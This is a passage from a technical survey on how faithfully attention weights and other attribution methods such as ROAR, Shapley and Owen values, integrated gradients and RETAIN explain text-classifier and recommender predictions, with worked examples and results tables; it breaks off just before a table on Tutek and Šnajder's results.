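Hooker and colleagues' ROAR (remove and retrain) procedure ranks the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance, replaces the top share with a uniform colour and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the ranking is good, these networks should be less accurate than networks trained on images with the same share of pixels replaced at random.

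A small artificial example shows the benefit of retraining. The data have 16 features, only four of them informative, and Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 useless features were gone.

Repeated evidence is a problem for both kinds of test. In the history with ten posts about sleepless nights, deleting one of them changes little, so even a faithful explanation has low comprehensiveness when few posts are deleted. It may still have good sufficiency, since a few of the posts are enough for the prediction. Retraining makes this worse, because the new network can learn to use whichever of the posts remain. Shapley values, another method, divide the credit among the repeated posts.

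In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) solve much of this problem by ranking the words again after each round. Their example is "The movie is great. I really liked it." They mask "great", retrain the network and compute a new ranking. The new network has to rely on "liked", so a faithful ranking now puts "liked" first, and they mask it in the next round. In practice they mask 10% of the tokens per round, so some words that carry the same information can remain.

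They applied this to LSTMs with attention, on many of the datasets that Jain and Wallace used. Their score measures how far accuracy falls below the accuracy with random masking, as a percentage of the largest possible fall. A score of 0 means the explanation does no better than random masking.

| Collection | Attention | Best of three gradient-based rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 66.5 | 57.4 |
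| Anemia (hospital notes) | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 29.8 | 32.5 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 15.7 | 37.8 |
| SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 36.5 | 18.7 |

Attention roughly matched or beat the best gradient-based ranking on every collection except SST. Madsen and colleagues conclude that attention can be faithful, depending on the task and the model. This result looks much more favourable to attention than the 2019 removal tests, but Madsen and colleagues didn't include attention times gradient, the ranking that did best in those tests.

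Retraining also means that if the highlighted words are good evidence for the label, removing them will tend to hurt any new network, whether or not the original one relied on them. The word weights that Jain and colleagues took from a logistic regression might well pass this test, although they contain no information about the LSTM. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. That is plausible on average, but it doesn't show which posts made a particular model flag a particular person. Madsen and colleagues accept that their method evaluates a type of model rather than one trained network.

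The method also requires a lot of computation. For each ranking and collection, ten masking levels with five random seeds each require about 50 training runs. Hooker and colleagues had to generate 540 modified image datasets to compare 18 rankings on three collections.

Deleting words can also reveal the label. If an explanation marks "bad" as important in negative reviews, masking it there leaves "bad" only in positive ones, and a new network can learn that the word signals a positive review. Madsen and colleagues say this can make a ranking look less faithful than it is, but never more. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a different flaw with images: the ROAR score is persistently biased towards blurry importance maps.

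### Training on masked inputs

Another remedy is to train the model on texts with parts missing. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every text to each training batch and keep only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the copy's tokens, chosen at random. They then use the same model for both the predictions and the deletion tests, so this method can score an explanation of a prediction about one person.

Training on masked copies lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing tokens. Comprehensiveness scores often fell sharply. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best of many random selections scored 0.56 with ordinary training and 0.32 with masked copies. Hase and colleagues attribute the higher score to unfamiliar inputs, because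 it is easier to find a deletion that disrupts a model's predictions if the model wasn't trained on texts with deletions. A model that seems easier to explain may therefore only be less robust.

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, mask the tokens that another attribution method ranks lowest and train the model's attention to match that method's ranking. They also make the model less sensitive to small changes in the input. On SST, attention's normalised comprehensiveness rose from 0.22 to 0.41, while that of a random order rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. Training took 2.1 times as long. The masked texts resemble those in a sufficiency test, which keeps the important words, more than those in a comprehensiveness test, which removes them.

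Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that developers should decide what would make explanations faithful and build it into training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore masked tokens, with anywhere from none to all of a text masked. It therefore learns that a mask means there is no information at that position, so a test can mask tokens without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

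Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the approach doesn't seem to rule out good performance. But training hides tokens at random, while a deletion test hides the most important ones together, so a review without its sentiment words may still be unusual input for a model trained on millions of masks.

### When a highly weighted unit counts against the prediction

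Removing the pasta sentence, which had the highest attention weight in the restaurant review, raised the probability of "service" from 64% to 78%. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test for such cases. It takes the unit $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight $w(x^*)$, ignoring signs, and measures how its removal changes the probability of the predicted class:

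$$\Delta C = p(x) - p(x \setminus x^*)$$

The explanation fails if $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Attention weights are never negative, so attention fails whenever removing the most attended unit raises the model's confidence. For the pasta sentence, $\Delta C$ is −0.14.

The table shows how often explanations failed, averaged over three ways of removing a unit. In VQA, which consists of questions about images, the units are parts of the image.

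| Ranking | Yelp reviews | AG News | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention with the sign of its gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention times the size of its gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention times gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The middle rows suggest that attention's lack of a sign, which Liu and colleagues emphasise, is only part of the problem. Using the sign alone keeps attention's top unit and corrects its direction. Using the size alone gives only positive scores, as attention does, but often chooses a different unit, and this reduced the failures at least as much as using the sign. Attention therefore often picks the wrong unit and also can't show when a unit counts against the prediction.

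Sufficiency and comprehensiveness largely fail to detect this fault. Liu and colleagues compared samples with failure rates from 0 to 100% and found almost the same scores on both measures. Both measures are averages covering up to half of the input, so other units easily hide the effect of the top one. Liu and colleagues' test has the opposite weakness, because it counts a rise of 0.001 in the probability as a failure, the same as a rise of 0.14. It works best when reported with the size of the change.

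### When accepted criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that a good explanation need not do well on every score, even for a simple model with four inputs. Their model outputs 20 when all four inputs are present, and adding an input never lowers the output. Dividing the outputs by 20 turns them into probabilities. The inputs could be four posts, with one explanation selecting posts 2 and 3 and another selecting posts 3 and 4.

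| Selected posts | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Posts 2 and 3 are the better explanation by sufficiency, but posts 3 and 4 are better by comprehensiveness. Both measurements are correct, and they disagree because sufficiency depends on the model's output from the selected posts alone, while comprehensiveness depends on its output from the remaining posts alone.

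Removing one post at a time lowers the probability by 0.60 for post 1, 0.15 for post 2, 0.10 for post 3 and 0.05 for post 4. An explanation that uses these drops as its importance values is perfect by the infidelity criterion, which measures how well importance values predict the effects of changes to the input. But its top two posts, 1 and 2, have a sufficiency of 0.95 and a comprehensiveness of 0.70, worse than both selections in the table.

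Shanklin and colleagues constructed this case, so it doesn't show how often such disagreement occurs with real explanations. The results from *ERASER* suggest it isn't rare. On film reviews, FEVER and MultiRC, the gradient ranking scored better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency.

They conclude that the term "faithful" doesn't specify which comparisons matter, and that the choice has to be justified by the purpose of the explanation. A reviewer who will read only the highlighted posts needs to know whether those posts are enough to produce the alert, which is a question of sufficiency. Someone who contests the alert wants to know whether it would disappear if the posts they can explain were removed, which is closer to comprehensiveness.

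Even with one criterion, a result may not carry over to another setting. In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, the fake-speech detector's attention weights matched the measured effects for replayed recordings but not for synthetic speech. The correlation for synthetic speech was negative, but the detector weighted only 13 layers of a speech encoder, too few to treat this as evidence of a reverse relationship.

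Another test in the same study suggests a likely reason. Blocking the attention component's entire output raised the error rate for replayed recordings from 2.00% to 2.76%, but lowered it for synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%. The detector didn't need the component for synthetic speech, so the component's weights reflected little that helped detection. A developer can run this test before scoring individual weights.

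## Other ways to attribute a prediction to words, sentences and posts

Attention weights come from a single step of a network's calculation. Other attribution methods cover the whole calculation, from the words to the class score. Some trace the score backwards through the network, and others change the input and run the network again.

The restaurant review is short enough that we can try all of these methods on it. Its three sentences have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the score in favour of "service" is 0.56. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the sentence vectors go straight into the pooling step, that a sentence's relevance score grows in proportion to its vector, and that an empty review scores 0.

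| Method | Pasta | Waiter | "Overpriced" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.06 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | −0.43 | 1.07 | −0.10 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.16 | 0.92 | −0.20 | 0.56 |
| Leave-one-out | −0.69 | 0.62 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| LIME | −0.23 | 1.38 | −0.52 | 0.63 |
| Shapley values | −0.25 | 1.35 | −0.54 | 0.56 |

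(The totals come from unrounded values.) All six alternatives give the waiter sentence the highest value, while attention ranks the pasta sentence first. The pasta sentence counts against the prediction under five of the six, because it takes weight away from the waiter sentence. The alternatives differ a lot in the values they give and in how much computation they need.

### Tracing the score backwards

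The gradient of a class score $f_c$ with respect to a word's embedding shows how the score responds to tiny changes in that embedding. Bastings and Filippova call this sensitivity and distinguish it from saliency, which is how much the word actually present affects the prediction. Gradient times input estimates saliency by taking the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

$$\nabla_{x_{it}} f_c \cdot x_{it}$$

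In a two-level model, the backward pass runs from the class score to the document vector, then to the sentence vectors and their relevance scores, and then through the word level to the embeddings. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all words for one class, however long the text is. Adding up the scores of the words in a sentence or post gives its score.

In the restaurant example, which starts from sentence vectors, the result for sentence $k$ is $a_k z_k + a_k e_k (z_k - y)$, where $e_k$ is the sentence's relevance score before the softmax. The first term is the sentence's contribution and the second is its effect on the weights. For the pasta sentence, these terms are 0.06 and −0.49.

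The method fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose a model's risk score rises with each post about despair but can't go above 1. If the person has written more than enough such posts to reach 1, a tiny change to any of them has no effect on the score, so every gradient is zero.

Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline $b$, such as embeddings of all zeros, and moving to the real input in $m$ equal steps. It averages the gradients along the way:

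$$(x_{it} - b_{it}) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_{it}} f_c\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)$$

This takes $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes. With enough steps, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, so word scores can be summed into post scores, and post scores into the person's total. This is not evidence of faithfulness because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, methods built to have this property pass any test of it trivially. The points between the baseline and the input are also blends that don't correspond to real words.

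Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score and divides it among the inputs of the last layer, then divides each share among the inputs of the layer before, and so on down to the words. For a weighted sum, the usual rule gives each input a share in proportion to its term in the sum. If the rule treats the attention weights as fixed, the shares at the sentence-level pooling step are exactly the contributions in the table. The method then divides the waiter sentence's contribution, 0.60, among its words.

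Relevance propagation also takes only one forward and one backward pass, but every type of layer needs its own rule, and the result depends on the rules. A rule that holds the attention weights fixed doesn't account for the weight that the pasta sentence takes from the others. If positive and negative terms nearly cancel in some layer, dividing by their small total can produce very large shares with opposite signs. Bastings and Filippova nevertheless cite a 2019 evaluation in which relevance propagation worked better than gradient-based methods on text classification.

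### Removing units and fitting a simple model

Leave-one-out scores a unit by how much the model's output drops when that unit is removed, $f_c(x) - f_c(x \setminus i)$. For $n$ units, it takes $n + 1$ forward passes. A history of 620 posts with 22 words each needs 621 passes for posts and 13,641 for words. A HAN can save much of this work because deleting a word changes only the vector of its own post. The network can reuse the other 619 post vectors and recompute only that one and the upper level.

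The effects of deleting individual words don't add up to the effect of deleting the whole post. Deleting a post can change the prediction even if deleting any one of its words doesn't, because other words repeat the same information.

LIME removes many random sets of units and fits a linear model to the outputs. If $S$ is the set of units left in place and $v(S)$ the model's output for it, LIME chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

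$$\sum_S \pi(S)\Big(v(S) - \beta_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\beta_i\Big)^2$$

where $\pi(S)$ gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the explanation for unit $i$. For the restaurant review, the table uses all eight possible copies with equal weight. A long text has far too many copies for that, so LIME draws a sample, and two samples can give different explanations. The choice of $\pi$ matters too, and a linear model can't represent units that matter only in combination.

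### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The method adds the units to an empty input one at a time, in random order, and records how much each one changes the output when it arrives. A unit's value is its average change over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[v(S_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i})\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is an order and $S_{\pi,i}$ the set of units that come before $i$ in it.

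The three sentences have six possible orders. The waiter sentence comes first in two of them and raises the score from 0 to 2.0. In one order it follows only the pasta sentence and adds 0.63, and in another it follows only "Overpriced" and adds 2.25. In the last two it completes the review and adds 0.62. The average increase over the six orders is 1.35.

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of units. That takes eight runs for three sentences, but for 620 posts the number of runs has 187 digits. In practice, researchers sample orders in which to add the units, and 100 orders take about 62,000 runs for a history of 620 posts. KernelSHAP reduces the work by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, but it weights the samples so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

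Despite their strong theoretical basis, these values may not predict the effect of an intervention. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. Shapley-based scores and integrated gradients correlated only weakly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28) and not significantly with its direction. These were internal features rather than words, so the result may not carry over to explanations of text.

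### Two posts, either of which is enough

Suppose a history contains two posts about despair, and the model's risk score is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Attentional pooling can easily produce this behavior when the two posts are nearly identical.

Leave-one-out gives each post 0 because the score stays at 1 when only that post is removed. A reader could wrongly conclude that neither post matters. With Shapley values, whichever post comes first in an order gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each post comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is one half.

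The results of the other methods depend on how the model combines evidence and on the methods' settings. If the model adds up the evidence from the posts and caps the sum at 1, gradient times input gives 0 for both posts, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 0.5 for each. LIME also gives 0.5 for each if all four combinations of posts have equal weight. It gives 0.2 for each if the weight is 1 for the full history, 0.5 for each history with one post, and 0.1 for the history with neither.

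Shapley values seem the better choice here, but they don't distinguish the case where either post is enough to raise the alert from the case where both are needed. When both are needed, the post added second gets all the credit, so each post again averages one half. The difference matters to a person contesting the alert, who has to explain both posts if either is enough, but only one if both are needed. Leave-one-out does distinguish the cases, giving each post 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so it is worth reporting both measures.

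### Values that respect the hierarchy

Shapley values for words add up to the total for the person, but they can give more credit to posts with more words. Suppose the first post has one word that is enough for the alert, and the second has two such words. The three words are interchangeable, so each gets one third of the credit, which gives the first post one third and the second two thirds. If Shapley values are computed for posts instead of words, each post gets one half.

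Owen values remove this conflict. They use the same average as Shapley values but allow only orders that keep each post's words together. The first post's word then gets one half, and the two words in the second post get a quarter each. In general, the values of a post's words add up to the post's Shapley value when posts are the units. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) calls this the group Shapley value.

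Owen values also take much less computation than exact Shapley values. For 50 words in ten posts of five words each, exact Shapley values need about 1.1 quadrillion subsets, while Owen values need about 155,000. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) uses Owen values for this reason to divide a reward among the parts of a generated text.

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extends the calculation to more than two levels, dividing image regions into smaller regions and finally into pixels. In a user's history, an extra level could group posts by topic. Ten similar posts about sleepless nights would then share the credit for one topic, and a reviewer would see the topic's total before each post's small share. But someone has to choose the groups, and the values depend on that choice.

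*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) saves time on inputs of up to 20,000 tokens by working down the hierarchy. It first computes values for whole documents, then for sentences in the high-value documents, and finally for words in the high-value sentences. Combined with other methods of speeding up the language model, this cut the time for word-level explanations from hours to minutes, and document-level explanations took seconds. However, the selection can miss repeated evidence. If ten near-identical posts each get a tenth of the credit, all ten could fall below the cut-off, and their words would never get a value.

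### The case for replacing attention, and the baseline problem

Bastings and Filippova prefer saliency methods because these address the developer's question directly, and they reject the argument that attention is more convenient. Computing a gradient takes one line of code, and most of the methods they discuss need at most one extra backward pass. They also find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could just use the gradients.

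The argument shows that attention weights measure the wrong thing, but it doesn't show that any particular alternative works well. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse a specific method, and they concede that some saliency methods give unreliable or unintuitive results. They add that a list of word scores is an explanation only in a very narrow sense, because it leaves out how words interact.

Neely and colleagues found that the methods also disagree with one another. One reason is that each measures the effect of a different change to the input. In the paper on Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. Its scores must predict the effects of certain changes to the input, and the model must have learned to handle such changes. They argue that gradients fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes, while people think in terms of whole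 words. Removal methods fail the second unless training included texts with parts missing.

Another reason is the baseline. The Shapley values in the table assume that an empty review scores 0. If the network scored it −0.9 instead, each sentence's value would rise by 0.3. The pasta sentence would go from −0.25 to 0.05 and seem to support the prediction slightly, although the review had not changed.

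Integrated gradients always give a score of 0 to a word whose embedding is identical to the baseline. The original HAN represents all rare words by one shared "unknown" embedding. If that embedding is the baseline, every rare word scores 0, while a baseline of zeros can give the same words high scores. Both results are correct, because the first compares the word with an unknown word and the second compares it with no signal. An explanation should therefore state its baseline, just as one based on contributions should state its zero point.

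### Comparisons on long medical notes

Medical coding is a demanding test because a system must assign several diagnosis and procedure codes to notes thousands of words long. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) gave each code its own attention weights and reported that these weights identify meaningful explanations, based on a physician's assessment. Most later studies also used attention. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) found no earlier study in this field that tested faithfulness or compared attention with other established methods.

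They did both, with a transformer that ends in one set of attention weights per code. The test set has 61 hospital discharge summaries, in which human coders had marked the evidence for each code. Edin and colleagues also propose a new method, AttInGrad, which multiplies a word's attention weight for code $j$ by the length of its gradient-times-input vector:

$$A_{jt}\,\Big\lVert x_t \odot \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_t} \Big\rVert_2$$

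The table shows averages over ten training runs. The first column is the F1 score for overlap with the marked evidence, in percent. The deletion scores cover the 100 top-ranked tokens and are fractions of the original probability.

| Method | Overlap | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Attention | 36.6 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
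| Attention rollout | 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Gradient times input | 31.6 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

Attention did better than we would expect from the 2019 tests. It beat both gradient methods on comprehensiveness and on overlap with the human evidence, but did worse on sufficiency. It was also less reliable, with a standard deviation in comprehensiveness of 0.08 between training runs, compared with 0.01 for gradient times input.

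Edin and colleagues traced much of this instability to punctuation marks and other tokens without letters or digits, which make up 32% of all tokens but only 6% of the marked evidence. Attention often ranked these tokens highly, and the more of them a training run had among its top five tokens, the worse its attention explanations scored. Edin and colleagues suspect that the encoder stores information about other words at these positions, and that the positions vary from run to run because training doesn't penalise any particular choice. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) offer a way to examine such positions by breaking their vectors down into readable features. They report that these features can clarify the hidden meaning of more than 90% of medically irrelevant tokens.

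This also explains part of AttInGrad's advantage. Gradient times input depends on how changes to the token itself affect the output, so it usually gives a comma a lower score than attention does. When Edin and colleagues set the scores of all such tokens to zero, AttInGrad's lead over attention in overlap fell from 5.0 points to 2.2. But the formula uses a vector's length, so its scores are never negative and can't show that a word counts against a code.

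LIME and KernelSHAP took about 45 minutes per document on a high-end graphics processor, so Edin and colleagues tested them on only one trained model, and only for overlap. LIME scored 36.1 and KernelSHAP 21.5, compared with 38.3 for attention and 39.9 for AttInGrad. KernelSHAP may have scored low partly because it is hard to estimate thousands of values from a limited sample.

Results on film reviews are similarly mixed. Li and colleagues, in a 2023 study of training methods for more faithful explanations, also scored explanations of ordinary classifiers. On IMDB reviews, normalised comprehensiveness was 0.31 for attention, 0.23 for gradient times input and 0.24 for integrated gradients. On the single sentences of SST, both gradient methods scored 0.26 and attention scored 0.22. Attention times its gradient did best on both datasets, with 0.48 on IMDB and 0.39 on SST.

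Attention looks much worse in a more recent medical comparison, *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026). Medical professionals marked evidence in 150 discharge summaries. The 200 most attended tokens from each of three coding models matched this evidence with F1 scores of 6.5% to 8.8%, while passages chosen by the language model Gemini 2-Flash scored 37.3%.

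However, the two figures are hard to compare. The annotators marked only about 13 tokens per code on average, so a list of 200 tokens could score little more than 12% even if it contained all of them. Gemini also received the code and looked for supporting text, rather than predicting the code itself. That text may help a human coder, but it doesn't explain why the coding model chose the code.

The same study suggests that the attended tokens do matter to the models' predictions. When the best of the three models was given only its 200 most attended tokens, 11–16% of the text, its precision fell by about 10% on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set. However, like Lynn and colleagues' test on Facebook messages, this test compares the model's output with the correct answers rather than with its original predictions.

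Attention weights can also be used as inputs to a better attribution method. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a second model to combine the weights of a language model's attention heads and predict the effects of removing parts of the text. Its scores are about as good as those of methods that need far more computation. This suggests that the heads together contain much of the information about removal effects, even if no single head's weights can serve as the explanation.

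### The smallest change that alters a recommendation

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different result. For a history $H$, it can be the smallest set of past events $R$ whose removal changes the top recommendation:

$$\min_{R \subseteq H} |R| \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{top}(H \setminus R) \neq \mathrm{top}(H)$$

Suppose an app recommends a dog video with a score of 0.9, ahead of a recipe with 0.6. The user has watched two other dog videos. Removing either one from the history leaves the score at 0.9, but removing both lowers it to 0.3. The smallest set of events whose removal changes the recommendation therefore contains both videos. Each has a leave-one-out value of 0, so a search that considered only single events would miss this explanation. The user can easily act on it, because deleting both videos from the history would make the app recommend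 the recipe instead.

Finding the smallest set can take a lot of computation. A history of 620 events has 191,890 pairs and about 39.5 million sets of three. Removing events in ranked order until the result changes, as Amini and Kosseim did with posts, is much faster, but the resulting set may be larger than necessary. Several sets may also tie for smallest, and a reader shown only one may think the other events didn't matter.

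*Attention Is Not the Only Choice* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) searches for small changes instead of small sets. Its recommender connects a user to a product through paths of earlier purchases, brands and categories. One method looks for the smallest change to a path's vector that clearly lowers the product's score. Another uses reinforcement learning to replace as few items on the paths as possible while lowering the score as much as possible. A path's importance is the resulting drop in the product's score.

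To test the explanations, they added an irrelevant path, for example from unrelated users, and trained each kind of explanation ten times. Attention failed to separate this path from the original ones, while the counterfactual method did better. In another test, they gave the recommender only the selected paths and measured how far its score moved from the original. On car products, the mean squared error was 0.656 for paths chosen by attention, 0.630 for random paths and 0.001 for each counterfactual method. Attention beat random selection on the other three datasets, but the counterfactual methods beat both on all four.

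The second test is better evidence about faithfulness, because in the first the recommender may have used the planted path even though it was irrelevant to the user's real interests. A high attention weight would then have accurately reflected a flaw in the model. Ruling this out would require removing the planted path and checking that the recommendation score stays the same.

Counterfactual explanations also differ from persuasive reasons. In *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) train a language model to write reasons for recommending places and reward it when the reasons improve the predictions. People preferred these explanations 61.5% of the time, but an explanation people prefer may not show them which past visits they would have to delete to get a different recommendation.

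## Models redesigned so that their weights explain more

Attribution methods leave a trained model unchanged, but a developer who can still change the model may be able to make its weights more informative. The weights are limited as explanations mainly because the encoder mixes units before the model weighs them, and because a weight doesn't show what the weighted vector contains. Most redesigns try to reduce the mixing. RETAIN, the 2016 model of clinic visits, also accounts for the vectors' content, because its score splits into one term for every medical code in every visit.

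### RETAIN step by step

In a HAN, recurrent networks produce the vectors and a small layer produces the weights. Choi and colleagues reversed these roles. RETAIN predicts a patient's risk in five steps:

1. It adds up the embeddings of the codes in each visit, $v_j = \sum_k x_{jk} e_k$, where $x_{jk}$ is 1 if visit $j$ includes code $k$ and 0 otherwise.
2. A recurrent network processes these vectors from the latest visit to the earliest and gives each visit a relevance score. A softmax turns the scores into visit weights $a_j$.
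3. Another recurrent network, running in the same direction, gives each visit a list $\beta_j$ of numbers between −1 and 1, with one number for each entry of the visit's vector.
4. The patient's vector is the weighted sum $c = \sum_j a_j\,(\beta_j \odot v_j)$.
5. A linear classifier turns this vector into a score, $y = w^\top c + b$, and then into a probability.

When the model makes a new prediction after every visit, running the networks backwards lets the relevance score of an old visit change, because the state at that visit depends on everything that has happened since. If the networks ran forwards, their state at the first visit would always be the same, so that visit's score could never change. Choi and colleagues also compare the backward order to the way a doctor starts with the patient's present condition.

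Substituting the earlier steps into the last one gives

$$y = b + \sum_j \sum_k x_{jk}\, a_j\, w^\top(\beta_j \odot e_k)$$

Each term is the contribution of one code in one visit. If the record contains measurements instead of codes, $x_{jk}$ is the measured value, and the contribution is that value times its coefficient.

For example, suppose embeddings have two entries, $w$ is (1, 1) and $b$ is 0. A patient's record lists a skin disorder at an old visit, and an irregular heartbeat and a blood thinner at a recent one.

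| Code | $a_j$ | $\beta_j$ | Embedding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disorder | 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.03 |
| Irregular heartbeat | 0.8 | (0.5, −0.5) | (3.0, 1.0) | 0.80 |
| Blood thinner | 0.8 | (0.5, −0.5) | (−1.0, 0.5) | −0.60 |

The score is 0.23. The visit weights show only that the recent visit has four times the weight of the old one. The contributions show that the recent visit's two codes largely cancel out. The same code can also have opposite effects in different visits. With a $\beta_j$ of (−0.5, 0.5), the irregular heartbeat would lower the score by 0.80.

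### What RETAIN costs and what its split leaves out

Choi and colleagues had records of 14,366,030 visits by 263,683 patients. To test heart failure prediction, they selected 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 similar patients who did not, and used the 18 months of records before the diagnosis. RETAIN reached an AUC of 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for a plain recurrent network and 0.7900 for logistic regression on code counts. The exact split therefore barely reduced accuracy. However, RETAIN needed about 30 passes through the training data instead of 10, and each pass took about as long.

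The split holds the weights fixed, so an input's contribution may differ from how much the score would change if that input were removed. In the example, deleting the blood thinner would raise the score by 0.60 if the weights stayed the same. But the networks might then give the recent visit a weight of 0.6 and the old one 0.4. With the same $\beta_j$, the score would rise by only 0.43, to 0.66.

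Choi and colleagues' own case study shows this. When they added two heart drugs to a patient's record, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions, but the positive contributions of two heart conditions at the last visit also shrank. The formula assigns this second change to the conditions, although the drugs caused it.

Reversing the order of the original record lowered the risk to 9.0%. The reversed record contains the same codes with the same embeddings, so the whole difference comes from the weights. RETAIN shows exactly how its weights enter the score, but the recurrent networks that compute them are as hard to understand as any others.

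Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues (2026) still use RETAIN in *RASPER* to encode a patient's medical codes. A language model then combines the result with summaries of the clinical notes to predict readmission and recommend medication. RETAIN gave the best overall results of the code encoders they compared. Used alone, it had an AUC of 0.673 for readmission on one hospital collection, the best of seven older neural models, and 0.657 on another, where it came fourth. The combined system reached 0.725 and 0.704. However, once RETAIN's output passes through a language model, the final score no longer splits into an exact term for each code.

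Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, recommend RETAIN-like models "with clear attention maps" for cancer records, but note that the reliability of attention weights as explanations is debated. A map of only the visit weights would not use RETAIN's main advantage. Clinicians would learn more from the signed contributions and a removal test.

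### Scaling the weights by word

RETAIN keeps context out of the vectors altogether. Chrysostomou and Aletras keep the contextualised vectors but multiply each by an additional score $s$ that depends only on the word itself:

$$c = \sum_t a_t\, s(x_t)\, h_t$$

In the simplest version of this task scaling, the model learns one number for each word in its vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by that number and adds up the entries to get $s$. "Delicious" thus has the same $s$ in every review, as it would in a model based on word counts. Another version, inspired by RETAIN, learns a separate number for each entry of the embedding.

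The table shows the effect of the simplest version in models that score relevance with a tanh layer like the HAN's. Results are averaged over five encoders and five collections.

| Ranking | Decisions flipped by deleting the top word | Share of words deleted before a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, ordinary model | 8.4% | 44% |
| Attention, with scaling | 7.3% | 39% |
| Attention times gradient, ordinary model | 11.7% | 32% |
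| Attention times gradient, with scaling | 14.0% | 17% |

Most of the gain is in attention times gradient, which follows from the formula, at least for a linear classifier. A word's contribution is $a_t\, s(x_t)\, z_t$, and the gradient with respect to the weight is $s(x_t)\, z_t$, so their product includes all three factors. The weight alone leaves out $s(x_t)$ and $z_t$, so a developer who adds task scaling but still displays only the attention weights shows the reader a smaller part of the calculation than before.

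The simplest version of scaling lowered the F1 score by at most 0.02 compared with the ordinary model, and raised it for some small models. The version inspired by RETAIN lowered BERT's F1 score on short film-review sentences from 0.91 to 0.85 in one setting.

Some of the improvement may have come from predictions becoming easier to flip rather than from a better ranking. Integrated gradients and other methods that don't use attention also usually needed fewer deletions in the scaled models. Chrysostomou and Aletras don't report results for a random ranking, which would have shown how much easier the predictions were to flip.

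### Keeping each vector close to its own word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, address the mixing more directly. A classifier only has to get the class right, so nothing in its training encourages the vector at "pasta" to retain information about pasta. They tried two ways of changing this in bidirectional LSTMs. One, called tying, adds a penalty for the distance between each word's embedding $e_t$ and its contextualised vector $h_t$:

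$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

where $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The other hides 15% of the words and trains the network to guess them as well as classify the text.

The table gives F1 scores in percent. The figures in brackets show how much each score changed when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the trained models' attention weights.

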